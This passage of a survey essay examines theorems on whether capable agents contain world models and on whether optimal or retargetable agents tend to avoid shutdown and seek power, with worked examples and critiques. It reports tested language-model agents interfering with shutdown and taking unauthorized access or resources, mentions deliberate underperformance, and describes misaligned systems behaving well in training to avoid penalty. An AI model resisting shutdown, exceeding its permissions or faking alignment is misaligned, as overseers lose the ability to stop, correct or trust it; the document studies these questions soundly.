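Asking about deeper goals soon stops improving the recovered model, but giving the agents more experience keeps improving it. This is because each agent built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it. After 10,000 steps, it had tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a 20 per cent chance from 100 trials is typically wrong by about 0.03. The procedure seems to have recovered the agents' own models, including their errors.

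The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find a model when there is one. To support the claim that capable agents must have a model, researchers would need to run the procedure on agents trained without an explicit one. Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem for agents that are nearly optimal according to their own model rather than in the real world. This version recovers the agent's model but, as they acknowledge, assumes that the agent has one.

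### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

Other researchers soon tried to prove the result from weaker assumptions. Cifuentes first allowed the agent to choose at random, as many trained agents do. The result still holds if δ is less than one half. Above that limit, it fails because an agent that always chooses a side by coin toss succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent while revealing nothing. The bound is also weaker. For the faulty switch with δ at 0.1, it rises from 0.10 to 0.18 with 25 attempts, and from 0.031 to 0.043 with 250.

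Cifuentes then dropped the assumption that the agent can see the state of its world. The theorem still holds with the same bound, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can move at random until it has made the required attempts, so it only needs to know which side to pick at the start, and it may never find out that it has achieved the goal.

This extension makes the result more general, but it also shows that the goals in the proof test knowledge of one probability and almost nothing else. The result can fail if we describe the goals by what the agent observes rather than by the true states. If every state looks the same, an agent can then be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. For example, if getting back from Right takes a long time, the penalized agent might aim for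 few successes even when many are more likely.

The third extension simplifies each goal to a choice between two sequences, one in which every attempt succeeds and one in which every attempt fails. With the faulty switch, one success has probability 0.3 and three failures in a row have probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so a perfect machine chooses the failures. Four failures in a row have probability 0.24, so it then chooses the success. From these two choices, we can infer that P is between 0.276 and 0.318, even though no sequence is longer than four attempts. As the goals get deeper, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

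### Competence on average

Both theorems still require the agent to do reasonably well at every goal in the set, which the agents in the experiment did not. Nayebi assumes only low average regret over the goals used to recover the probabilities, and also allows the agent to make random choices. This assumption fits trained systems better, but it adds a term to the bound that is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper.

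The faulty switch shows why. Suppose the machine believes that the switch works 35 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 30 per cent. With 250 attempts, it picks the wrong side at 12 of the 251 limits, and its average regret is about 3 per cent. At the worst of these limits it succeeds only about 6 per cent as often as it could, so it would not be competent by the original theorem's definition. The average does not reveal this failure or the wrong belief behind it. Deeper goals do not help, because the error stays at 0.05 and the machine still picks the wrong side at about 5 per cent of the limits.

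For agents that cannot see the whole state, Nayebi asks about future observations instead of hidden states. This avoids the problem of the blind agent that doesn't know it has succeeded, but makes probabilities harder to recover. Suppose a lamp is about to turn green or red for good, and green is more likely. An agent can bet on or against any pattern of future colours. The best bet depends only on whether the pattern includes "green throughout", so it is the same whether the chance of green is 60 or 90 per cent. Repeating the observation doesn't help because the colour never changes, so even perfect bets of this kind cannot reveal the probability.

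An agent's choices can reveal the probability of an event if the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 1 per cent, it can be as high as 0.15. The tests can take only one step, which supports the suggestion that a graded scale matters more than a long horizon.

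### Information in one optimal policy

Harwood and colleagues drop the requirement of competence at many goals. Their agent has to maximize only one reward function over states, but it must be exactly optimal. The function can be any that doesn't give every state the same reward. With n states and m actions, an observer who knows nothing about the environment would learn n log₂ m bits about it from seeing the agent's policy.

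The proof depends on symmetry. With m actions and n states, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. If a policy is optimal in one environment, any other policy is optimal in a matching environment where the effects of the actions are swapped. An observer who starts with a uniform distribution over all environments should therefore regard every policy as equally likely to be optimal. Ties almost never occur, so learning which policy is optimal rules out all but 1/mⁿ of the possible environments.

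For the two-room machine, this gives 2 bits. If Right is the rewarded room, we can infer from the optimal policy which action is more likely to lead to Right from each room, but not how likely. In a world the size of the experiment's, with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries about 46 bits, while a full description of the world needs 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent that is perfect at one task may therefore reveal very little about how its world works.

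The exact figure also depends on the observer's starting beliefs. If the observer of the two-room machine already believes that "switch" has a 90 per cent chance of being the better action in each room, independently of the other room, the optimal policy carries only 0.94 bits. Harwood and colleagues extend their result to other starting distributions, but only those that are symmetric across the actions.

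### What the extensions have in common

| Result | How the agent chooses | What it sees | Competence required | What its choices reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Without randomness | The true state | Within δ of the best on every goal | Transition probabilities |
| Cifuentes, first two extensions | Possibly at random | Possibly only part of the state | The same, with δ below one half | Transition probabilities |
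| Nayebi | Possibly at random | The true state or only part of it | Low average regret on a chosen set of bets | Probabilities of transitions or future observations |
| Harwood and colleagues | Without randomness | The true state | Exactly optimal for one reward function | Which action is best in each state |

Each assumption in the middle three columns has now been varied at least once, and some version of the conclusion held each time. This is useful evidence that the original result did not depend on perfect information or a lack of randomness. But the derivations are not independent, because Cifuentes and Nayebi both rely on the lemma from the original proof that gives the best possible chance of success at its special goals.

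All four papers also assume that the world has a finite number of states and that its probabilities never change. An AI agent working on the internet encounters new websites and people who change their behaviour in response to it. Varying what the agent can see in a fixed, finite world gives no reason to think the result holds in a world that is neither fixed nor finite.

The original proof also depends on the assumption that the agent can always get back to where it was. Suppose Right is a pit the machine cannot escape. It can succeed at most once, because it can make no more attempts after falling in. For the goals in that proof, its choices would then show only whether the chance of falling in is above or below one half. Deleting a file without a backup or sending money to a stranger may be just as irreversible, and we would especially like an agent to understand the consequences of such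 actions.

### Structure in the tasks and structure in the agent

Nayebi also derives conclusions about how an agent organizes its information. One is that tests which fall into separate groups select for "informational modularity". For example, if an agent has low average regret on an evaluation that includes bets about the weather and bets about machinery, its memory must distinguish between situations within each group that call for opposite, confident bets.

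This holds less strictly for groups that make up a smaller share of the evaluation. Suppose two situations count as calling for opposite, confident bets if an event has at least a 75 per cent chance in one and at most a 25 per cent chance in the other. If the average regret is 1 per cent and weather bets make up half of the evaluation, the agent's memory can confuse such situations in at most 6 per cent of the cases drawn to test it on the weather. If weather bets make up a tenth of the evaluation, the limit is 30 per cent.

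However, the evaluator chooses the groups. A single tangled memory satisfies the theorem as well as two separate ones, as long as it preserves the necessary distinctions. If the evaluator put all the bets into one group, the same agent would no longer count as modular in this sense, even though nothing inside it had changed.

Another result concerns changing conditions, which Nayebi calls regimes. Suppose a pump usually restarts after a fault, but not during a flood, and the latest reading is the same either way. An agent that bets well in both conditions must remember whether there is a flood. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to emotions, which also influence behaviour across many tasks, but does not claim that the agent feels anything. A heating controller with a summer mode and a winter mode would also have such a variable.

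In both results, structure in the tasks reappears as structure in the agent. The proofs are still informative, because they show how much confusion a given level of performance allows. But they do not show that competence in general produces modules or anything like emotions. To apply them to a real agent, we would need to show that its training tasks had the relevant structure and that it performed well on them.

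Nayebi also proves that two agents with almost no regret on the same bets will divide situations up in the same way, apart from relabelling. The proof also assumes that neither agent's memory makes distinctions that are unnecessary for the bets. As with Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, an agent with plenty of spare memory may not satisfy this assumption.

### Causes and counterfactuals

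An earlier theorem has a stronger premise and a stronger conclusion. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned a causal model of its world if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment, rather than to new goals.

Handling new environments requires more knowledge than handling new goals in a familiar one. Richens and colleagues show this using a state with two parts, where one part causes the other. For example, a valve in a greenhouse might be open exactly when a pipe is hot. An agent that can predict both from one moment to the next can plan for any goal without knowing whether the open valve heats the pipe or the hot pipe opens the valve. It needs to know this only if something changes the usual relationship, such as someone wedging the valve open.

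If choosing an action counts as intervening in the world, knowing the transition probabilities includes knowing the effects of the agent's own actions. It doesn't necessarily include knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi shows this with two worlds in which each of two actions succeeds half the time. A hidden coin flip determines the result in the first world, whatever the agent does, and determines which action works in the second. After a success, the other action would also have succeeded in the first world but would have failed in the second. Because the two worlds have the same transition probabilities, no level of competence at the goals in these theorems distinguishes them.

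### Containing a model and using one

The term "world model" covers several things. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use it for models that predict dynamics, for video generators and for learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. For theorems about competence, we need to separate three claims:

1. The agent's policy determines the dynamics of its world, so that an outsider could work them out from its choices.
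2. The agent represents these dynamics internally.
3. The agent uses the representation to plan.

Theorem 1 proves only that the policy encodes a world model. Richens and colleagues state clearly that it does not establish that the agent uses the model in any particular way, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows. The result is still stronger than a coherence theorem, which may assign beliefs to an agent whether or not they are true, because Theorem 1 recovers the actual probabilities.

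A lookup table shows how the first claim can be true without the third. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and with 25 attempts there are 26 goals for each transition, one per limit. An agent could store the best first move for all of these goals in a table with 52,000 entries and move at random after that. It would never predict or plan anything, but an outsider could still work out every transition probability from its choices.

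A table covering every goal of that depth would be impossibly large, so an agent that succeeded at all of them would have to compress its knowledge. Storing the transition probabilities is an efficient way to do that. This makes the second claim plausible for very general agents, but the argument depends on memory limits that the theorem does not assume.

Richens and colleagues argue that a network's activations, the numbers it computes while responding, must contain a world model because the network's policy is a function of them. But the activations at one moment only have to determine the response to one goal. The proof combines responses to many goals, so the information in the world model could be spread across the network's weights without ever appearing together in its activations.

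The paper's title changed from "General agents need world models", as Cifuentes cites it, to "General agents contain world models" in the published version. "Contain" fits the theorem better, because "need" suggests that agents rely on the model, which is closer to the third claim than to the first.

### Tests on trained networks

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks test the second claim more directly. They train a simple program, called a probe, to read the state of the world from a network's activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. To find out whether a network uses the representation a probe finds, researchers alter that representation and check whether the network's behaviour changes as if the world had changed.

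Richens and colleagues warn in a footnote that this test can be circular. Researchers who assume that the network will adapt sensibly when someone alters its representation are assuming competence under interventions, and by the 2024 theorem an agent with that competence already has a causal model. The test isn't circular if researchers observe the network adapting sensibly in an experiment where it could have failed to, but the result is then evidence only about the changes they tried.

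*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) raises another problem with probes. Several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which one the network relies on. The paper therefore tests how a trained network generalizes from a small amount of new information. If the network has learned the underlying state of a game, then even in a new task it should treat two move sequences alike when they lead to the same position, and be able to treat them differently when they lead to different positions.

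Vafa and colleagues' main example compares a network with Kepler and Newton. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but only Newton's laws explained the orbits and applied to other problems. The researchers trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted them accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the gravitational forces on the planets. Its predictions of the forces were poor and implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the data they used.

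The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on Othello showed a similar weakness. In new tasks, the networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the full state of the board. Networks that did better on the test also did better when trained for new tasks that depended on the underlying state.

None of this contradicts Theorem 1, which doesn't cover these networks because they predicted sequences and did not pursue goals. The two papers also use different standards for a world model. Richens and colleagues require only accurate predictions of the next state, so Kepler's rules would count, while Vafa and colleagues require the network to apply what it has learned to other questions.

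The results do count against a further suggestion by Richens and colleagues, that an agent which learns a set of simple tasks may acquire enough knowledge to generalize, in principle, to any task. They write that this could explain why large models develop unexpected abilities. The orbit network's training data largely determined the forces, but the network did not use what it had learned to predict them. Information that an outsider could extract from a system may therefore be of little use to the system. The networks were trained on a single narrow domain, so the experiments do not show how often this happens in systems with much broader training.

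### Five questions about the world-model theorems

The theorem can tell us something new if we infer an agent's competence on the special goals from its success at other tasks. If we instead check its competence on those goals one by one, we find the probabilities in the process, before we apply the theorem. The result of Harwood and colleagues has a related difficulty, since we can seldom be sure that a policy is exactly optimal without already knowing how the environment works.

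The most important assumption is that the agent is competent at goals that compare a probability with a graded scale. Without such goals, we can infer much less, and sometimes nothing, from the agent's choices about how large the probabilities are. This is the case with short-sighted agents, fair bets on a lamp, or a single reward function. The assumptions about randomness and what the agent can see turned out to matter less.

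Within about a year of the original paper, researchers varied its decisive assumption by simplifying the goals, replacing them with bets on observations, or replacing them with a single reward. These variations show that the conclusion depends on which tasks the agent is good at, not just how many. None of the four papers considers a world that keeps changing or has no fixed list of states.

The result weakens gradually as the failure rate rises, and it stops covering rare outcomes first. There are two exceptions. An agent that is allowed to choose at random may reveal nothing once its failure rate reaches one half. If an agent is good only on average, some error can remain no matter how deep the goals are.

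We can check the premises in a small artificial world, but not on a language-model agent that works with real software. Nobody can list the states of its environment, reset it to the same state hundreds of times or calculate the best possible chance of success. An agent could also have an accurate model and still fail the competence condition because it plans badly, as Richens and colleagues note, or because it deliberately performs poorly. If a system can answer questions, it is more direct to ask it what will happen and check whether it is right.

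## Power-seeking theorems and what holds for most reward functions

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to resist being switched off, whatever its goal. A system whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both fail if somebody turned them off too early, and both could use more money and computing power. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name "instrumental convergence thesis" for the idea that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same things, because those things help achieve almost any of them.

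Power-seeking theorems formalize part of this thesis. They treat the agent's goal as unknown and count the goals for which a given choice would be best, whereas the world-model theorems start from what an agent can do.

### Counting reward functions

The best-known results come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider a world with finitely many states and an agent that follows an optimal policy for some reward function. We can show how the counting works by adding a hall with an off button and a door to the two-room machine example. If the machine presses the button, it enters a state called Off and stays there for good. If it goes through the door, it enters Left and can then stay or switch between Left and Right, but it can't return to the hall.

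Suppose one of these three states gives a reward of 3 per move, another gives 2 and the third gives 1. Off keeps giving its reward after the machine shuts down. The machine maximizes its average reward over an endless future, so only where it settles matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards.

| Off | Left | Right | Where the machine settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
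| 2 | 3 | 1 | Left |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Avoiding shutdown is optimal in four of the six cases. The proof works by swapping rewards between states. If Off is the best state, swapping its reward with Left's makes Left best, and swapping it with Right's makes Right best. No two of these swaps produce the same reward function, so for each reward function that makes shutting down optimal, at least two make staying on optimal. The argument doesn't depend on the numbers 3, 2 and 1. With a thousand lasting states behind the door, there would be a thousand swaps, and the ratio would be at least a thousand to one.

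Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by counting the ways a function's rewards can be rearranged among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour it as oppose it. They compare this to a vote, but note in a footnote that giving each rearrangement one vote is a choice, and that people may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others.

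Power has a separate definition. Roughly, a state's power is the average reward per move that an agent could achieve from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the weight the agent gives to the next move's reward relative to this one's, V*(s) is the highest total reward it can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which it can no longer change. The factor in front turns the total into an average. Over the six reward functions in the table, Left has more power than Off (about 2.67 versus 2) because a machine in Left can always choose the better of two rooms. If rewards are instead random numbers between 0 and 1, a machine can expect a reward of 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two, and n/(n + 1) with n.

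In this example, how often the machine avoids shutdown depends on how much weight it gives to future rewards. A machine that considers only the reward from its next move compares Off with Left and ignores Right, so it avoids shutdown in three of the six cases. With the rewards in the table, the number rises to four when the discount factor γ is more than one half. The added case is the one where Off gives 2, Left gives 1 and Right gives 3. When γ is below one half, the machine chooses Off in that case, because the later reward from Right doesn't make up for the low reward from Left.

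### When the powerful choice is not the best one

If power is the ability to achieve goals, it may seem trivially true that agents with goals seek power. After Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem, Turner similarly conceded in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that one relationship between power and optimal behaviour in an early version of the work was "a bit tautological". Both sides of the equation depended on the same quantity. The result compared how much each possibility contributes to power, but calculating those contributions required already knowing how often each possibility was optimal.

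The post also gives an example in which the optimal choice is usually not the one that gives the most power. A student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Someone who finishes trade school can still go to college, so trade school leaves all three careers open and gives more power. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, two-thirds of students should go straight to college, because trade school would only delay them.

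Turner and colleagues put a version of this example in an appendix to answer the objection that their result is a tautology. With random rewards, one state has power 3/4 and the other 2/3, yet moving to the second is optimal twice as often. So the link between power and optimal choice is not true by definition, and it can fail. It holds when an agent must choose between two separate regions, one of which contains a copy of everything the other offers. Shutdown is their main example because a machine that is off can't do what it could have done while on.

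### Dreamland and the counting of states

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the number of states is relevant to how an agent behaves. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep or counting goats. An agent in Dreamland can move freely among these states but can never leave.

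Suppose the off button leads to a Dreamland with five states. Counting Left and Right, the machine can now settle in seven states, and each is the best one in a seventh of the possible orderings. The best state is therefore in Dreamland in five cases out of seven. By the same argument that showed the machine tends to avoid shutdown, it now tends to press the button, doing so in five cases out of seven, compared with one out of three before.

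Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, then shutdown avoidance is easy to fix, and the theorem doesn't establish a lasting threat. If a sophisticated agent would see that counting sheep and counting goats are much the same, and value them alike, then we can't judge how attractive a region is by counting its states, so we can't infer that shutdown is unattractive from the fact that it is a single state.

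The second answer seems right to me because it fits how we'd describe any ordinary agent. The theorem then needs an account of which differences between states matter.

The mathematics doesn't determine which set of reward functions to count. We can describe the same machine in several ways, depending on what we allow its goals to be about, and what holds for most reward functions may change with the description.

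| What goals can depend on | Ways to be shut down | Ways to stay on | Share of orderings that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the machine is on | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The state it settles in | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The sequence of states over three moves | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The sequence of buttons pressed over three moves, including presses that do nothing once it is off | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| The state it settles in, with Dreamland in place of Off | 5 | 2 | 2/7 |

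Turner has noted the same pattern more generally. The tendency to avoid shutdown is strong for goals about everything an agent observes over time, weaker for goals about states, and absent for goals that can also depend on the agent's actions. Coherence theorems needed a similar limit on what utility may depend on. Turner has also pointed out that real reward functions depend on a few features of the world, such as points scored, so most ways of rearranging rewards among individual states produce goals that nobody would specify. Counting features instead of states would deal with Dreamland if an agent's goals ignored the difference between sheep and goats. But then we would have to know which features the agent's goals depend on, and the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge.

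### From useful power to dangerous power

Thorstad's other objections concern the step from the theorem to the risk that AI systems will take control from humanity. The first is that, to support the case for that risk, the theorem would have to show that many agents will pursue something so far that humanity permanently loses power. Showing that an agent would avoid shutdown helps answer people who say we could turn off a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that the system would be dangerous. Power in Turner's sense is a better position to achieve one's goals, so even an agent whose goal is to save the whales can gain it.

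Turner and colleagues do go further and explicitly conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their theorems don't include any other agents, so Thorstad is right that the conjecture needs its own argument.

Thorstad also separates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because other things matter too. In the theorem, a single reward function already includes everything the agent cares about, so an aversion to robbery would appear as a low reward for the states that follow a robbery. The difficulty remains, though, because we still need to know how likely such an aversion is.

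Thorstad calls the third objection the motivational inertness of involution, where an involution is a swap of rewards between states. An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do with rearranged values doesn't affect its behaviour. The rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't show that the first person could easily have been like that. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime more likely.

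Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes the same point about designers. We want to know what will happen given the choices developers will actually make, and a theorem that assumes nothing about those choices shows at most that developers need to use some judgment. Thorstad also complains that these arguments portray AI systems as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand why they shouldn't. This complaint is weaker because, as Thorstad acknowledges, an agent can understand a moral reason without acting on it.

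### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Trained systems are seldom optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result doesn't depend on optimality. It replaces optimality with a property called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if, whenever it leads to one kind of outcome, we can change its settings so that it leads to another kind instead. For an agent that maximizes reward, the settings are the reward function, and swapping two rewards changes where it goes. If n different swaps each turn a choice to shut down into a choice to stay on, and no two of them ever produce the same settings, then at least n times as many settings favour staying on as favour shutting down.

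The machine in the hall can make its decision in many ways. The table shows how many of the six reward functions make it more likely to stay on than to shut down, and how many do the opposite.

| How the machine chooses where to settle | More likely to stay on | Equally likely | More likely to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best state | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The worst state | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random from the states that pay at least 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
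| At random from all three states | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Off | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A machine that always seeks the worst state avoids shutdown as often as one that seeks the best. The result therefore comes from two of the three places to settle being behind the door, not from the machine's success at getting reward. The machine in the last row isn't retargetable, because no change to its rewards affects what it does.

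A machine that picks a random place to settle differs from one that presses random buttons, since the second would shut down half the time. But the first machine must be able to reach the place it picks. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game whose first room is hard to leave. An older learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave that room, whatever rewards are assigned to items in other rooms. An algorithm that explores better can learn to fetch a sword from another room if swords earn more reward than keys. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to retarget, and that the tendency to seek power will therefore grow with capability.

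In the same game, the result depends on what we rearrange. Suppose the player has five possible first actions and will die unless it goes down the ladder. If we rearrange rewards among final outcomes, most reward functions favour going down and surviving. If we instead rearrange rewards among the actions themselves, and the player picks the action with the highest reward, it chooses something else and dies in four-fifths of the orderings. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference and regard agents that choose by outcomes as both more useful and more worrying.

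This robustness analysis shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on optimality, which was assumed for convenience. But all the variations count each rearrangement equally, so their agreement can't show whether equal counting is sound.

### From all goals to goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to replace that step with something closer to training. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, which may differ from the reward its developers used, and that the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for that goal. Many goals usually meet this condition. In CoinRun, a video game, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to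 the end.

Suppose the trained agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. The rewards its goal gives to the new states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so we can rearrange them in any way and the goal will still fit that behaviour. If a patient enough agent can reach and revisit n lasting states by carrying on, then at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit make it avoid shutdown. For the machine in the hall, n is 2 and the share is two-thirds.

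This is a step towards trained agents, because the goals no longer have to come from the set of all possible goals. But Krakovna and Kramar also strengthened the result by having the agent collect the reward for shutting down only once, while it can collect the reward for a lasting state repeatedly. They also assume that no reward is negative.

These two assumptions can determine whether the machine shuts down. Suppose Off gives its reward once and then nothing, and γ is above two-thirds, so later rewards carry substantial weight. If the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, the machine avoids shutdown in all six cases, because even 2 per move soon adds up to more than a single reward of 3. If they are −1, −2 and −3, it shuts down in all six, because that is the only way to stop losing points. Developers often give an agent a small penalty for each move so that it doesn't waste time, and such penalties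 could give it a reason to end early. Krakovna and Kramar list nonnegative rewards among the simplifying assumptions they would like someone to relax.

They also assume that training picks at random from the goals that fit, but CoinRun suggests otherwise. If the agent's goal had assigned random values to the unfamiliar levels, the agent would have wandered off to arbitrary places. Instead, it ran to the end of the level as it had in training, though its developers hadn't intended it to learn that. If goals generally carry over from training in this way, what an agent does about shutdown will depend on which patterns it learned, and the number of states it could reach will matter much less.

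### Chance, loops and one-way streets

Critics have also disputed how many environments the original theorems cover. The proofs require one region of the environment to contain an exact copy of everything the agent could do in another, and random events can easily break this condition. For example, if a ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, a player who stays alive can't guarantee any particular final screen, while dying immediately always leads to the same one.

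Suppose the floor in the two rooms is slippery, so that the machine lands in the wrong room on 10 per cent of its moves, and the three states have rewards of 10, 9.5 and 0. When Off gives 9.5, the machine can average at most 9 by staying on. It therefore shuts down whenever Off gives 9.5 or 10, which is four of the six cases, so it is false that most rearrangements of every reward function favour staying on. But few reward functions have two nearly equal best states and a much worse third. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that staying on is better falls only from 67 to 63 per cent. This fits Turner's reply that agents would hardly stop trying to survive because the world had become slightly irregular. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events make their conditions hard to meet, and hope for a theorem about regions that are only almost alike.

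A different problem arises when an agent can stay in one place. For example, suppose an agent is on a one-way street with five positions, the last of which is Off. At each position it can stay or move forward, but it can never go back. From the first position, moving forward is optimal in four cases out of five, because the best position is probably somewhere ahead. Yet moving forward permanently gives up an option, so the usually optimal move reduces power. Turner replies that such agents still tend to end up somewhere other than Off, which is true here in four cases out of five. The theorem is about where an agent settles. It doesn't show that each step will tend to preserve options, as some readers have assumed.

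### How much power can predict

*Instrumental divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, examines what can be said about instrumental convergence without the details of any particular environment. As Thorstad summarizes it, the paper finds that if we assume little about what an agent wants, only a few things are worth pursuing for most goals: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow doesn't think that seeking power over people follows from these. Disempowering humanity could even remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

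Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. Tarsney studies agents that maximize expected utility and have random utility functions. The coherence theorems don't establish that capable agents in general maximize expected utility. Tarsney also assumes that swapping the utilities of two outcomes leaves a utility function equally likely, that no range of utility functions is ruled out, and that agents indifferent to everything have probability zero. An option is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and in Tarsney's simplest sense, an agent gains power if it keeps all its options and gains at least one more. Under these assumptions, a random agent is more likely to choose the position with more power. If that position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and may accept some loss or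 risk to get it.

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. Tarsney accepts that these first results are elementary, but thinks they are still informative because they apply to survival, free information and, more loosely, money and computing power. Real choices usually close off some options while opening others, so Tarsney also compares positions by the size of their sets of options, allowing outcomes to be swapped. This works in some cases, but no ranking can cover every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer.

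An example with four outcomes shows why. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the other three. In the other position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the other three.

| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
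| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent is easily pleased and wants the power to prevent a disaster, while the second is demanding and wants the power to bring about a triumph. Rearranging the utilities changes which outcome is the disaster or the triumph, but it never makes an easily pleased agent demanding. To predict which position an agent will choose, we have to know whether it is easily pleased or demanding.

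Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may have limited predictive value, with an important exception for agents that could gain nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would have every possible option, so almost any agent would want nearly absolute power unless it is already doing well by its own standards or would lose a lot by trying. The thesis is therefore more predictive for a system with a good chance of taking over the world than for one that must coexist with many others of similar strength. Tarsney adds that power in this sense need not come at anyone's expense. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza the others suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

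### What the theorems are good for

The best case for the theorems is that they show a machine can avoid shutdown without a human-like survival instinct, which sceptics have said it would need. None of the reward functions in the six-case table refers to survival, but the machine stays on in four cases because the state with the highest reward is behind the door. If nobody has specially chosen an agent's goal, we have no reason to expect that goal to favour shutdown, so training has to produce one that does.

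Turner and colleagues make a similar point. They say that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power in these environments. But we do have prior information, because designers try to specify good reward functions. They add that specifying one may still be hard.

A small calculation shows how much depends on training. Suppose that 95 per cent of the time, training produces a goal that leads the machine to accept shutdown, and otherwise it produces a random goal. With two rooms behind the door, the machine avoids shutdown in 3.3 per cent of cases, and with a thousand rooms in 5 per cent. Adding 998 rooms raises the figure by less than two percentage points, whereas halving the rate of training failures halves it. The theorem describes what happens when training fails, assuming the resulting goal is random, but not how often training fails.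 Even 5 per cent could be far too high for a system that nobody could stop.

How hard it is to get training right is a separate dispute. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith expects systems that plan strategically towards problematic objectives to have incentives to seek power by default. He also takes seriously the possibility that training systems not to seek power in unintended ways isn't very hard when people try to do it, whereas human evolution involved no such effort.

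Both papers treat the reward function, at least loosely, as a description of what a trained agent wants, which Turner later argued is a mistake. Reward in training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the resulting network need not want reward, just as a dog trained with biscuits may come to enjoy fetching sticks. Turner and Tadepalli mention this in a footnote. Turner still finds the mathematics beautiful, but now regards the focus on optimal policies as a distraction for alignment research and thinks the paper on retargetability is more likely to apply to real training.

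### Evidence from tested agents

Shutdown avoidance is no longer just a theoretical possibility. In 2025 and 2026, testers reported that some language-model agents interfered with attempts to shut them down when a shutdown would have left a task unfinished, while other models complied. Developers and testers also described agents that obtained access or resources nobody had given them.

It is less clear that this behaviour supports the theorems. An agent that avoids shutdown to finish a task fits Bostrom's reasoning well, since staying on helps it finish. But its goal came from an instruction, and one goal is no evidence about what most goals would favour. Training could also produce the behaviour directly, if developers rewarded agents for finishing tasks and seldom for stopping when told to. A model might also have learned it from stories about machines that refuse to be turned off, or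 misunderstood which instruction had priority.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo and colleagues, describes another route. A system with misaligned goals may behave well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalize anything else. The high reward it earns then strengthens the goals that led it to behave this way. In this case, training favours goals that motivate power-seeking, so such goals could become common even if they made up a tiny share of all possible goals.

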